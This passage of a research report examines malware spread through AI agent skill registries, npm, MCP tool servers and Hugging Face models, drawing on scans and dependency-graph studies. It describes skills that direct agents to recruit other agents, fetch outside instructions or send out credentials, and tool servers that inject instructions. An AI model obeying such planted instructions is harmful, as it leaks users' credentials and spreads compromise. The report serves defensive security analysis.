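ChainDrop infected another publisher's package within three minutes of its first major release. The difference may come from who installed the software. Build machines download *keyv* constantly, while the MemTensor plugin runs only for people who use that memory service with OpenClaw, and perhaps few of them maintain packages. The attackers may also never have instructed the malware to publish.

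The Tensorlake release of 8 October belongs in the same group. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) links it to the ChainDrop malware.

#### The "semantic worm" on ClawHub

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (5 February 2026) described a ClawHub skill called *wake-up*, presented as a "collective consciousness" for AI agents. The skill's author instructs each agent to recruit others. Each new recruit registers with a website and names the agent that referred it, and the website counts "infections". The agent also reads a task file every four hours, which sends it back to the website for new instructions.

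VirusTotal called this a "semantic worm" because it relies on agents understanding and following a text. VirusTotal thought the skill looked like an art project or a social experiment, but worried that the same method could turn a company's agent into a trusted source of bad recommendations. It did not say how many agents had joined.

The skill fits the three links awkwardly. The first requires an agent to obey the instructions, which a model may refuse to do. The second is unusually easy because the agent only needs some way to send messages to other agents or to people, not a publishing credential. The third requires whoever receives the recommendation to install the skill.

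If every recruit installs the same entry from ClawHub, ClawHub could stop further installs by deleting that one skill, however many agents recommend it. Deleting a single entry would not work against Shai-Hulud. If agents instead passed on the full text of the instructions, each agent would become a new source. This incident produced no data on whether agents reliably do that, so experiments would have to test it.

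#### SANDWORM_MODE

In February 2026, a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE placed malicious packages on npm under names similar to those of popular tools. Three imitated Claude Code and one imitated OpenClaw. The malware could spread using stolen npm and GitHub logins, much as Shai-Hulud did, and it added rogue tool servers to the settings of AI coding assistants.

The tool servers gave the attackers a second way to influence a victim's machine. The malware was ordinary code, but a tool server also supplies text to the language model, and that text could instruct the agent to do things the code had not done. ChainDrop's changes to coding assistants six months later only restarted its code.

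The look-alike names suggest that the attackers uploaded these packages themselves. A spreading worm would probably leave infected versions of real projects, as the Shai-Hulud outbreaks did.

### One-to-many distribution

#### ClawHavoc

The largest known attack on a skill registry began in late January 2026. The security company Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones (The Hacker News, 2026). Koi attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills came with fake setup requirements that led users to install Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and other data from Macs.

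Many later accounts put ClawHavoc at 1,184 skills. That number comes from *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, and it differs from Koi's figure for at least three reasons.

- Antiy counted every malicious package in ClawHub's history up to 5 February, including those that ClawHub had already removed. Koi counted the malicious skills within one sample.
- The attackers were still uploading. VirusTotal (2026) had analysed 314 skills from an account called *hightower6eu* by 2 February and noted that the number was growing. Antiy attributed 677 to the same account three days later.
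- Antiy included other kinds of attack. Its list covers a fake weather tool that stole keys for paid AI services, and a fake cryptocurrency tool that gave outsiders control of the machine.

The figure of 1,184 therefore seems to be Antiy's count of all the malicious packages it found on ClawHub, most of which probably belonged to ClawHavoc.

Twelve accounts uploaded all of them, and two of those accounts uploaded 90%. Tencent describes the 12 as "compromised publisher accounts", which would mean the attackers had taken over real developers' accounts, but Antiy says the attackers registered as developers themselves. At the time, ClawHub required only a GitHub account that was at least a week old.

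If the attackers stole the 12 accounts, they did by hand what a worm does automatically, which is to publish through its victims' accounts. In Antiy's version, they opened the accounts themselves, so no victim became a publisher. This version seems more likely, since someone who can open an account for free has little need to steal one.

Tencent also reports 247,693 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency, and says that five of the seven most downloaded skills were malicious at the peak. The number of installations does not reliably indicate the number of victims, because someone who installed a fake tool usually still had to follow its instructions and install another program. Antiy thought technically skilled people were especially likely to do so, because they were used to AI tools with complicated setup steps.

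The download counts may also have been wrong. According to Tencent, the security company Silverfort found a weakness in March 2026 that let outsiders inflate them, and used it to push a test skill to the top of ClawHub's rankings. In the same test, OpenClaw agents choosing skills for themselves favoured the ones with the most downloads. A highly ranked malicious skill could therefore reach new users without any person choosing it, which would make the third link much faster.

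Antiy found 60 malicious packages from one account still available after the cleanup had removed most of the others. These 60 packages had 14,285 downloads in total.

ClawHavoc meets only the first condition of the test. Atomic Stealer can steal a developer's keys, but neither the skills nor the malware used victims' accounts to publish new skills. The campaign grew because a few people kept uploading malicious skills.

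#### Cloned skills on skills.sh

In August 2026, the security company Zenity reported a campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes how attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless at first. Once they had attracted enough installs, the attackers added instructions for agents to collect and send out passwords, cloud keys and other credentials.

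Users can rarely tell a copied skill from the original by its name. Jia and colleagues found that 58.73% of 1.43 million public skills shared a name with at least one other skill. Most of these are presumably harmless, so a shared name is also weak evidence that a skill is malicious.

One family of copied skills had more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity stressed that this figure did not count unique users, and it could not say how many people had fallen victim. The total also seems to include installs from before the skills became malicious. Anyone who had copied an early version into a project and never updated it would not have received the malicious instructions, but the install would still count.

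The stolen data included package manager tokens, the credentials a worm would need. As TechRadar describes them, the skills sent these tokens to the attackers but did not publish anything with them. An attacker could have used the tokens later to infect npm packages, but that would have taken further work.

Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty entries apparently created to reserve names for future attacks. Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills Zenity had identified, but users still had to delete their own copies.

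#### AIR's test skill

*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the security company AIR released a harmless fake skill to see how far it would get. AIR put the skill on a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, rated the skill safe.

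The skill collected only the user's email address. If AIR reached its total of 26,000 by counting the addresses it received, that is the number of agents that acted on the skill, which would make it a count of infections. It is the closest figure to one in this section, but AIR did the counting and has an interest in showing that existing scanners fail.

AIR published the skill and paid for the advertisement, so the distribution was entirely one-to-many. The test still suggests that initial distribution can be easy, because an unknown publisher reached thousands of agents without stealing an account or infecting a popular skill.

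#### Plugins and tool servers on npm

Attackers have also put fake or altered OpenClaw software on npm. *GhostClaw Unmasked* (Palas, March 2026) describes a package that posed as an OpenClaw installer. The package stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, then gave the attackers lasting control of the computer.

The harm in other cases was narrower. OSV's *Malicious code in @signetai/signet-memory-openclaw (npm)* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a memory plugin that read the user's Claude Code login, attached it to requests to Anthropic, and disguised those requests as coming from Claude Code. GhostClaw and this plugin each count as one package in a tally of malicious packages, although their effects on a user are very different.

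GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Shadanai/Openclaw package* (2026) reports an OpenClaw package that contained malware from the 31 March 2026 attack on axios, a popular npm library. The malware was inside the package itself, so removing the infected versions of axios from npm would not have removed it from the package.

*postmark-mcp*, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service, was an early case of a malicious tool server. Koi reported in September 2025 that its publisher had released an update that secretly sent a copy of each email to an outside address. Earlier versions had worked normally, and emails still reached their intended recipients, so neither the user nor the agent had an obvious reason to suspect anything. The package did not publish copies of itself.

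#### Shared prompts

Evidence about shared prompts is much thinner. VirusTotal described a ClawHub skill called *devinism*, whose author presented it as "the first AI religion" and a "benign memetic virus". Its installer adds reminders to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, the instruction files that OpenClaw reads in every session. Deleting the skill may leave those reminders in place, and the agent will keep reading them.

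This makes the first link much stronger than it is for an ordinary skill, which an agent reads only when a task matches it. VirusTotal's description does not include the other two links, although the skill compares itself to a virus. The altered files stay on one machine unless somebody puts them in a repository that other people copy. An agent with write access to such a repository could do that, but *devinism* does not seem to instruct it to.

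In June 2025, the security company Noma disclosed a flaw it called AgentSmith in LangSmith's Prompt Hub, a public library where developers share prompts and ready-made agents. Someone who tried a malicious agent from the library could unknowingly send their messages and access keys through a server run by the agent's publisher. Noma demonstrated how to steal data from many users of one shared agent, but the flaw did not by itself make those users publish anything. LangChain, which runs the library, had fixed the flaw in November 2024.

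### How much malicious material registries hold

Several organisations have scanned ClawHub and other registries. Some looked for skills that someone had written to cause harm, while others looked for flaws such as exposed passwords or excessive permissions. A flawed skill may have been written in good faith, so the two kinds of result should not be added together.

Unit 42 cites an early scan by the antivirus company Bitdefender. Tencent cites *ToxicSkills*, a study by the security company Snyk, and *SkillProbe*, an academic audit from Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

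| Scan | Sample | Method | Found malicious | Found flawed or risky | Sells security products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 ClawHub skills, about 1 February 2026 | Audit with help from an OpenClaw agent | 341 (11.9%) | – | Yes |
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills from the first few weeks | Search for malicious payloads | About 17% | – | Yes |
| Antiy | ClawHub's history up to 5 February 2026 | Analysis of malware samples | 1,184, with no share given | – | Yes |
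| Snyk | 3,984 skills for four agent platforms | Security scan | – | Over 280 with leaked credentials (7%) | Yes |
| SkillProbe | 2,500 ClawHub skills, March 2026 | Academic security audit | – | Over 90% of the highly downloaded skills | No |
| Tencent | Nearly 50,000 ClawHub skills, April 2026 | Tencent's own AI security scanner | No overall share given | About 25% can read and write files | Promotes its own scanner |

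The early malicious shares of 12% and 17% mostly reflect how quickly a few people could upload skills. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's sample would have contained six malicious skills out of 2,522, or about 0.2%. A share of all listed skills also doesn't measure the risk to users, which depends on which skills people install.

These percentages also go out of date quickly. ClawHub had fewer than 2,000 skills in January 2026 and about 50,000 in April, according to Tencent. Janus and Simpson put the total above 70,000 in June. A few hundred malicious uploads would have made up a large part of the registry in January but less than 1% of it in June.

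The later scans give no comparable figure for the share of malicious skills. Tencent says many of the cruder malicious skills had disappeared by April, while better-disguised ones remained. Its main example was a skill that had passed ClawHub's official checks and could have given an outsider control of the user's computer. The outsider's server no longer worked, so Tencent built a substitute to demonstrate the attack. This one example shows that the checks could miss a dangerous skill, but not how often they did.

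Some of Tencent's percentages are also hard to reconcile. It reports that 27,818 skills, or 74.6%, asked for network access, but 27,818 is only 56% of 50,000. The stated percentage implies a total of about 37,300, so Tencent may have left out skills that declared no permissions. Either way, skills that check the weather or search the web normally need network access.

Over 90% of the most downloaded skills failed SkillProbe's audit, so the audit is probably detecting common weaknesses rather than attacks. The result still suggests that popularity is a poor sign of safety, which matters when people and agents use download counts to choose skills.

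Companies also disagree about what counts as malicious. Janus and Simpson include skills that secretly enrol agents in cryptocurrency schemes. These skills may contain no malware, so a scan that looks only for known malicious programs would not flag them.

Even unintentional flaws in a skill can help a worm spread. Anyone who downloaded the skills could read the credentials that Snyk found in them. If any of those credentials allowed publishing, an attacker could have altered the owner's skills without first infecting the owner's computer. The published total does not separate publishing credentials from others, such as keys to a weather service.

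Tencent's figures on publishers may better indicate how far a worm could spread. It counted 15,427 developers behind the nearly 50,000 skills, or about three skills each, so a worm that stole a typical developer's login could alter only a few. But the 20 most prolific developers had published 5,422 skills, an average of 271 each, and one account had released 955 in three months. A worm that stole one of those logins could infect hundreds of skills at once, much as a single theft may have exposed all 141 ServiceTitan packages to ChainDrop.

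Some of the largest accounts probably belong to people who generate skills in bulk, and Tencent suspects that three similarly named accounts with 551 skills share one operator. If few people use those skills, infecting all of them would produce a high count of infected skills but few victims.

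## Dependency graphs of agent skills and tool servers

How far a malicious skill, package or tool server could spread depends on how many other items build on it. Researchers study this with a dependency graph, which shows each item as a point and each dependency as an arrow. Tracing the arrows backwards from an item shows everything that would be exposed if an attacker took it over. The graph also shows choke points, places that most routes of spread must pass through, where one control can protect many users.

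npm has had such maps for about a decade. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, proposed a mathematical model of one for skills, but did not map a real registry. Jia and colleagues published a large map of real skills in July 2026. Tool servers still have only partial ones.

### Mapping 1.4 million skills

Jia and colleagues built their map from SkillsMP, a site that indexes public skill files on GitHub. On 6 June 2026 it listed 1,640,440 skills, and the team downloaded 1,434,046 of them (87%). Most of the others had broken links or had gone private. The number of public skills had grown ninefold in three months, so percentages from that day may already have changed a good deal.

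For npm, a researcher can read each package's own list of dependencies. Only 1.40% of the skills had a field that could hold such a list, although 36.60% depended on something. The team therefore wrote a program, SkillDepAnalyzer, that works in three steps:

1. It searches the skill's metadata, instructions and scripts for anything that might be a dependency, such as an install command or a sentence that mentions a tool server.
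2. It judges the evidence. An install command counts straight away. A package name in ordinary prose counts only if a registry has a package with exactly that name and the surrounding text suggests that the skill needs it. For other skills, the program also looks for a matching repository or file path. It sets weak candidates aside.
3. It looks up the dependencies of each confirmed package and skill, then the dependencies of those, and so on. It does not follow outside services any further.

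To test the program, two researchers independently read 500 skills and wrote down every dependency they found. They agreed on nearly all of them and settled on a final list of 1,586. The program found 98% of that list (its recall), and 92% of the dependencies it reported were correct (its precision). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.95 out of a possible 1. F1 is low if either recall or precision is low. A general-purpose language model scored 0.52 on the same task.

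The program also scored 0.95 on 100 skills whose links to other skills ran three to five levels deep.

Precision across the whole collection may be lower than 92%. The researchers chose the 500 skills to include many dependencies, about three per skill on average, whereas almost two thirds of the full collection had none. The full collection therefore has far more text in which the program could mistake an example for a requirement. Packages were its weakest category, and even in the test, 11% of the package dependencies it reported were wrong.

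### Skills, packages and services

The team counted direct dependencies on other skills, software packages and outside services such as tool servers.

| The skill depends directly on | Number of skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Another skill | 127,891 | 8.92% |
| A software package | 221,925 | 15.48% |
| An outside service | 319,013 | 22.25% |
| At least one of these | 524,802 | 36.60% |
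| All three | 11,041 | 0.77% |

These shares limit how far an attack could spread. Even if every skill that depends on another skill relied on the same malicious one, fewer than 9% of the collection would be exposed. Packages could reach further, because 15.48% of skills use them directly and others inherit them from the skills they depend on. The total would be 24.4% if every skill with a skill dependency inherited at least one package and none had packages of its own. The maximum exposure through packages is therefore between 15.48% and 24.4%.

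Any single item would reach far less than its ceiling because skills have different dependencies. The size of the shortfall depends on how unevenly skills share those dependencies.

### Concentration

Jia and colleagues measured this unevenness with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every package has the same number of dependents and close to 1 if a single package has nearly all of them. The normalised version adjusts for the number of packages, so researchers can compare registries of different sizes. For example, if ten packages have 100 dependents between them, the normalised index is 0 when each has ten and 0.90 when one has 91 and the others have one each.

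The team found a normalised Gini of 0.925 for links to skills and 0.944 for links to packages. They compared these with 0.87 for npm and concluded that skills already depend on a narrower core than npm packages do. The npm figure comes from *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (Decan, Mens and Grosjean, 2019) and describes npm on 1 January 2017, more than nine years before the 2026 skills data.

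The two calculations may also differ. Decan and colleagues included only packages that at least one other package required, but Jia and colleagues do not specify whether they did the same. If they also counted skills that nothing depends on, those zeros would have raised the index.

Despite the high Gini, links are spread across many items. The 20 most used skills receive 14.12% of all links between skills, and the 20 most used packages receive about 8.8% of links to packages. Guarding those 20 packages would leave more than 90% of the links to packages uncovered. The npm study found a similar pattern on a larger scale. About 6% of the required packages received over 80% of the dependencies, but that 6% was thousands of packages.

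### Hidden packages

A skill can bring in many packages that its own file doesn't list. The most extreme example, *windows-95-web-designer*, lists three other skills and no packages. Those three skills depend on others, and the whole chain contains 1,754 packages.

The median skill has half as many indirect dependencies as direct ones, while the top 1% have at least 130 times as many indirect as direct. Jia and colleagues found that these top skills tend to coordinate a long task by calling several other skills, each with its own dependencies.

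Most of the exposure to npm and PyPI comes from hidden packages, which a skill reaches only through another skill. They accounted for 71.87% of the cases where a skill led to an npm package and 73.33% of those for PyPI. For example, 1,495 skills directly request *rimraf*, a small npm tool for deleting files and folders, and another 5,160 inherit it from other skills.

For a worm, the main effect of a link between two skills may therefore be to bring npm packages to users who never chose them, rather than to pass malicious instructions from one skill to the next.

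### Cycles and shared names

Many skills refer to each other in a circle. For example, a skill for hunting network intruders may recommend one for writing detection rules, which recommends the first one back. According to Jia and colleagues, 30.41% of skills with dependencies lead to at least one such cycle. This percentage presumably covers only skills that depend on other skills, because 30.41% of the 524,802 skills with any dependency would be about 159,600, more than the 127,891 that link to other skills.

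When skills depend on each other in a cycle, taking over any one of them exposes all the others. One such cycle contains 140 skills about Bitcoin custody, but they all come from a single project, so someone who stole the owner's login could probably change all of them anyway. A cycle that spans several owners would matter more, but the study does not report how many cycles do.

Shared names make the dependency graph less certain. More than half of all skills share a name with another, and 99.31% of those shared names belong to skills with different contents. When a skill's instructions refer to "code-review", that name may match dozens of unrelated skills. SkillDepAnalyzer picks the best match using clues such as the repository, the owner and the number of GitHub stars. Some links in the graph may therefore point to the wrong skill, and an agent that has only the name could also choose the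 wrong one.

### An exposure estimate

Jia and colleagues also traced which skills depend on items involved in known attacks. The next table compares their counts with the whole collection. It includes *rimraf* for comparison, although the study reports no attack on it. The last column gives the skills that depend on the item only through another dependency.

| Item | Skills that lead to it | Share of 1,434,046 skills | Only indirectly |
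|---|---|---|---|
| *rimraf* | 6,655 | 0.46% | 5,160 (78%) |
| *axios*, attacked in March 2026 | 3,413 | 0.24% | 3,345 (98%) |
| Skills publicly reported as malicious | 194 | 0.014% | 26 (13%) |
| *nx*, attacked in 2025 | 81 | 0.006% | 53 (65%) |
| Tool servers publicly reported as vulnerable or malicious | 29 | 0.002% | 27 (93%) |

The 26 skills in the third row are 13.40% of the 194 affected skills, or about one in 55,000 of all skills. The paper's text calls them "about 13.40% of skills", which is easy to misread. The other 168 affected skills presumably carry one of the reported labels themselves or name such a skill directly. The study therefore found very little spread of known malicious skills through dependencies.

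The table may omit a package that reaches many more skills than *rimraf* does. The team chose *axios* and *nx* because attackers had already used them, and did not publish a ranking of packages by how many skills they reach.

#### From exposure to infection

These figures don't measure infections. An arrow that the program inferred from a sentence may never lead to an installation, because the agent may ignore the sentence or already have what it needs. The map also includes optional dependencies, which many users will skip.

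The map also doesn't record which version a user would get. The team collected the skills more than two months after the attack on *axios*, so the 3,413 skills are ones that could bring in a future malicious release, not ones that carried the malware. The team inspected affected skills and found that their install instructions often gave no version number, which makes the computer fetch the current release.

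Copies can make the count too high or too low. A malicious update to a skill cannot reach its copies. But if a copy includes an instruction to install *axios* without specifying a version, the agent will still fetch the newest release.

The largest gap is that nobody has measured how many people use each of the 1.4 million skills. Many probably have no users besides their author. The following calculation shows how much depends on such unknowns. Its first number comes from the study, and the rest are invented for illustration.

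- 3,413 skills lead to *axios*. If each had 20 users, and nobody used two of them, 68,260 people would be exposed.
- On a given day, one in five of them does something that makes the agent install the skill's packages afresh. That leaves 13,652.
- The malicious release is available for three hours, an eighth of the day, and the installations are spread evenly. About 1,700 people fall within that window.
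- Half of these installations really include *axios*, and half of those machines run the malicious code. About 430 people are infected, or 0.6% of those exposed.
- If one in 50 of them holds a login that can publish npm packages, the worm gains eight or nine new publishers.

If each skill had 200 users instead of 20, every later number would be ten times as large. The graph alone cannot show whether an attack on *axios* would infect 40 skill users or 40,000. The graph is more useful for comparing routes, because most of them share the same unknowns.

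### What npm's graph looked like

npm shows how concentrated a dependency graph can become as a registry matures. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, analysed 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers, with data up to April 2018. Someone who installed an average package was also trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. The five packages with the widest reach each lay beneath between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or 20% to 25% of the registry.

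Fewer than 9% of skills currently depend on any other skill. Even if all of them depended on the same one, it would reach less than half the share of its registry that npm's top packages reached in 2018.

The study also measured how many packages an attacker could reach with one maintainer's login, counting everything built on that person's packages. In 2015, 59 maintainers could each reach more than 10,000 packages, and by 2018 there were 391. The study then built a group of maintainers by repeatedly adding the one who brought in the most new packages. Twenty people, or one maintainer in 10,000, were enough to reach more than half of npm.

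This result matters more for worms than the figures for single packages, because a worm spreads by stealing maintainers' access. But the researchers used the whole dependency graph to choose those 20 people, while a worm uses whatever logins it finds, and most maintainers have little reach. Zimmermann and colleagues also counted a package as reachable even if it accepted only one older version of its dependency, so a new malicious release might not have reached it.

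These figures are out of date, as npm has since grown to more than three million packages. A later study, *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025), used a September 2023 snapshot of 1,566,434 packages and 7,873,239 dependencies. It weighted packages by downloads and followed only dependencies that accept new releases automatically. For simplicity, it assumed that every dependency does, since most did. If an attacker took over a random one of the 1,000 most influential packages, affected packages would account for an average of 1.93% of all npm downloads.

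That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's 25%, which was the share of packages that the top five could reach. The later study gives an average over 1,000 possible targets, weighted by downloads. At about 12 billion npm downloads a day in 2024, 1.93% would be roughly 230 million. As with the figures for *keyv*, most of those downloads would not come from separate people.

Two other studies also found strong concentration, although neither dealt with worms. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) modelled how PyPI is affected when maintainers do more or less work on their packages, and found that 0.10% of packages accounted for about 80% of the total effect. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that fixing the most common known security flaws in npm packages would greatly reduce exposure across the registry.

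### Tool servers

Research on tool servers has focused on counting them and looking for flaws. For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), Guo, Hao and colleagues collected listings from six online directories in summer 2025. More than half of the listings were abandoned, empty or otherwise unusable, which left 8,060 working servers. Of these, 55.0% used JavaScript and 38.3% used Python.

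Over 93% of the servers used languages whose programmers normally get their libraries from npm or PyPI. Guo and colleagues name *axios* among the popular libraries that could spread a fault to many servers at once. A malicious *axios* release could thus reach some skills and some tool servers on the same day, even if they had no connection with each other. Guo and colleagues counted only the libraries that each server lists directly, so they probably underestimated how many servers share a given library.

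MCP development kits, the ready-made code that lets a program communicate over the protocol, may be a narrower choke point. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) separated real tool servers from other software by keeping only packages that depended on a known kit. They reasoned that every tool server must use at least one. A programmer could write that code from scratch, but few have a reason to. If their reasoning is right, almost every tool server depends on one of a few kits, and the kit maintainers' accounts deserve unusually strong protection.

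*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the official MCP Registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. About 73% of the records pointed to a package, 36% gave the address of a remote server, and some did both.

The operator of a remote server can change what users receive without releasing anything, which exposes users to changes that a package graph does not show. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one recorded version, 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. The protocol does not notify users of such a move. Kraishan thought most of the moves were routine, but pointed out that neither the registry nor the user's software could distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

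His larger figure, 40.6%, is the share of these servers that had changed "silently", meaning that the description or destination changed while the name and other identifiers stayed the same. But most of them had only rewritten their descriptions. The registry does not record servers' tool definitions, which are the text the language model reads, so it cannot show how often that text changed.

Kraishan also searched the code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions to the model and found none. His scanner looked for known patterns, so it could have missed a disguised instruction. Still, the result suggests that such crude attacks were very rare in the official registry. By then, npm worms had already infected several tool servers through their packages.

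### Copied skills

People also spread skills by copying them, which creates no dependency. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 137,470 skills from SkillsMP and found 1.06 million pairs similar enough to be copies or adaptations. These pairs involved 66.8% of the skills, and in 95.3% of the pairs the two skills had different authors.

The 66.8% figure could be too high. The program compared about five billion pairs to find its matches. If it wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 10,000, it would produce 500,000 false matches, nearly half of all the matches it found. The main test contained only 150 unrelated pairs, too few to rule out such an error rate. The researchers acknowledge that the program may be less precise on the full collection than in the test.

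Exact copies are more certain, but the two large studies disagree on how common they are. Zhu and colleagues found that 14.6% of skills were exact duplicates, while Jia and colleagues found that only 0.52% of files were identical in a much larger collection from the same site, SkillsMP. The site may have removed duplicates between the two studies, or the teams may have counted them differently.

Copying skills could spread malware if people copied the malicious code along with the useful parts. Zhu and colleagues checked 22 skills that carried malware from the ClawHavoc campaign. Many other skills closely resembled them, but only three of these matches were with a skill that carried the same malware. The data do not show who copied whom, but the attackers probably copied harmless skills and added malware to them, so most of the look-alikes would be the originals or other people's clean copies.

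There is little sign that other people passed on the malicious versions, which is mildly reassuring because they had been public since early 2026 in a community that copies heavily. But ClawHub had removed most of them quickly, so few people had much time to copy them.

Copies also end up in ordinary software projects. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) searched 5,876 project repositories on GitHub and found 23,199 skills. The researchers compared these with skills on skills.sh to identify those copied from the registry. They checked 30 of the matches by hand and judged 28 to be real copies. Anyone who wanted to warn the users of a malicious skill would have to search for copies in much the same way.

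The ten most prolific authors in Zhu and colleagues' collection published 24.7% of its skills, or about 3,400 each. Many of them were republishing other people's work. As with the largest accounts on ClawHub, one stolen login could let a worm alter many skills. A dependency graph would not reveal this risk, because it shows which items depend on each other, not who can change them.

### Choke points and the likelier route

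npm and PyPI are the broadest choke points in these graphs. Skills, local tool servers and ordinary programs all take packages from them, so removing one malicious release stops new installations by all three groups. Removing a malicious skill from a skill registry does much less, because other sites and projects may hold copies.

Some npm packages offer far more control over the spread of malicious updates than others. He et al. simulated having the maintainers of a few packages check every update and pass only safe versions on to their users. They chose packages that had many downloads and lay on many paths through the dependency graph. Protecting 20 of them cut average exposure by 51%, and protecting 100 cut it by 76%. This required a feature that npm did not have, and with the features it did have, the reductions were 12% and 30%. The simulation also assumed that maintainers would catch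 every malicious update, so real reductions would be smaller.

The PyPI study found that even a small set of important packages can have many maintainers, and an attacker may need only one of their logins. Protecting just a few packages can therefore be a lot of work.

The most prolific skill publishers are also a choke point. Securing the ten most prolific publishers' accounts would protect about a quarter of the skills in Zhu and colleagues' collection from a stolen login, but it would not protect people who had already copied those skills.

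On this evidence, a worm is more likely to spread through the npm packages that skills depend on than through links from one skill to another. More skills depend on packages than on other skills. A malicious package also contains ordinary code, which, once run, doesn't depend on a language model following instructions, and worms have already spread through npm many times. The difference is greatest for copied skills, which can keep fetching new packages long after they stop receiving new instructions.

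Links between skills still matter because they account for most of the hidden npm packages. They could matter more if skill registries adopted automatic updates and proper dependency lists, because a malicious update would then spread between skills much as it does between npm packages.

None of these studies measured how many skill users also maintain npm packages. If few do, a worm that reached them through a package could steal their passwords and files but would gain few new packages to spread through. Skills would then add victims to an npm outbreak without making it spread much faster.

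## Reuse of unsafe models and datasets on model hubs

Most developers download an AI model from a model hub instead of training one from scratch, and either use it as it is or train it further on their own data. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,556,240 models and 810,087 datasets on Hugging Face, the largest hub, on 3 February 2026. A downloaded model may be able to run a stranger's code, depending on the file format and the settings of the program that opens it.

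### How models and datasets can run code

A publisher has to save a model as a file before anyone can download it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the file formats into two groups. Data-based formats hold values in a fixed layout, while code-based formats hold instructions that the user's computer runs to rebuild the model when it loads the file.

The most important code-based format is Pickle, a general way of saving Python objects. A Pickle file can make Python fetch a function from an installed library, run it with chosen inputs, and change objects already in memory. Legitimate model files use these abilities to rebuild the model, but a malicious file can use them to run commands before the user gives the model any input. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several other model formats with the same weakness.

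The safetensors format prevents a model file from running code when it is loaded, because the file holds only data and can't specify functions to call. It contains the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, along with their names and dimensions. The program that opens the file copies these numbers into a model whose structure the program already has. The weights can still make the model give bad answers.

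The model's structure still has to be defined somewhere, which leaves a second route for running code. If a model needs code that the standard libraries lack, its publisher can put Python files in the repository beside the weights. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models, is supposed to run those files only if the user turns on *trust_remote_code*. Once that option is on, the code runs even if the weights are in safetensors. The safeguard has failed at least once. VPNCentral's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs* describes a flaw, fixed in version 5.3.0, that let a repository's code run without the expected warning.

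Datasets can similarly carry code in a script that fetches and arranges the data. Running the script means trusting the dataset's publisher as much as one would trust the author of a package.

People who need a Pickle file can open it with a restricted loader, which runs only approved instructions. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, includes one, and *PickleBall* (2025) presents another. But restricted loaders also reject some harmless models. Qin and colleagues point out that PickleBall's loader failed on 51 of the 252 harmless models in its own evaluation, including 36 of 51 from YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. A developer whose model won't load has a reason to turn the restriction off.

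Pickle remains common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found Pickle files in 929 (9.3%). Their publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Older repositories probably use Pickle more often, since many predate the safer formats. *PickleBall* found that downloads of Pickle models were still rising in March 2025, and that publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old file in place.

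### Where flagged models end up

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced what happens to suspicious models after a scanner flags them. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models listed in January 2026 in a database run by Protect AI, a security company whose scanner is built into the hub. The flags cover three kinds of threat: code that runs when a program loads a model file, hidden changes to a model's structure that distort its answers to certain inputs, and unsafe operations that run while the model is in use.

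The researchers searched GitHub for the exact name of every flagged model. They then searched Hugging Face for models derived from the flagged ones, and for Spaces, the small web applications that the hub hosts.

| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that also publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
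| Models derived from them | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models, 43 of them also flagged |
| Hosted applications | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Developers were therefore far more likely to mention a flagged model in a program than to build a new model on it. Nearly half of the derived models (206 of 419) come from just four flagged models, assuming that none of the 206 has two of the four as parents.

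One of the four, which Nguyen and colleagues call *distilbert-student* for short, is a small model that classifies text as positive or negative. It has been downloaded more than 655,000 times, and the scanner flagged its Pickle file as able to run code. The researchers found 594 references to it in 449 GitHub repositories. Five of those repositories publish container images (ready-to-run bundles of a program and everything it needs) that include the model. It also appears in 82 hosted applications, and the 24 models derived from it have 11,925 downloads in total.

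Suppose the file really did contain malicious instructions. The consequences would differ between these groups:

- A developer whose program loads the Pickle file would run the instructions on their own machine.
- A visitor to one of the 82 applications would not. If the application loads the file, the instructions run on the server that hosts it, where they could reach whatever the application can reach.
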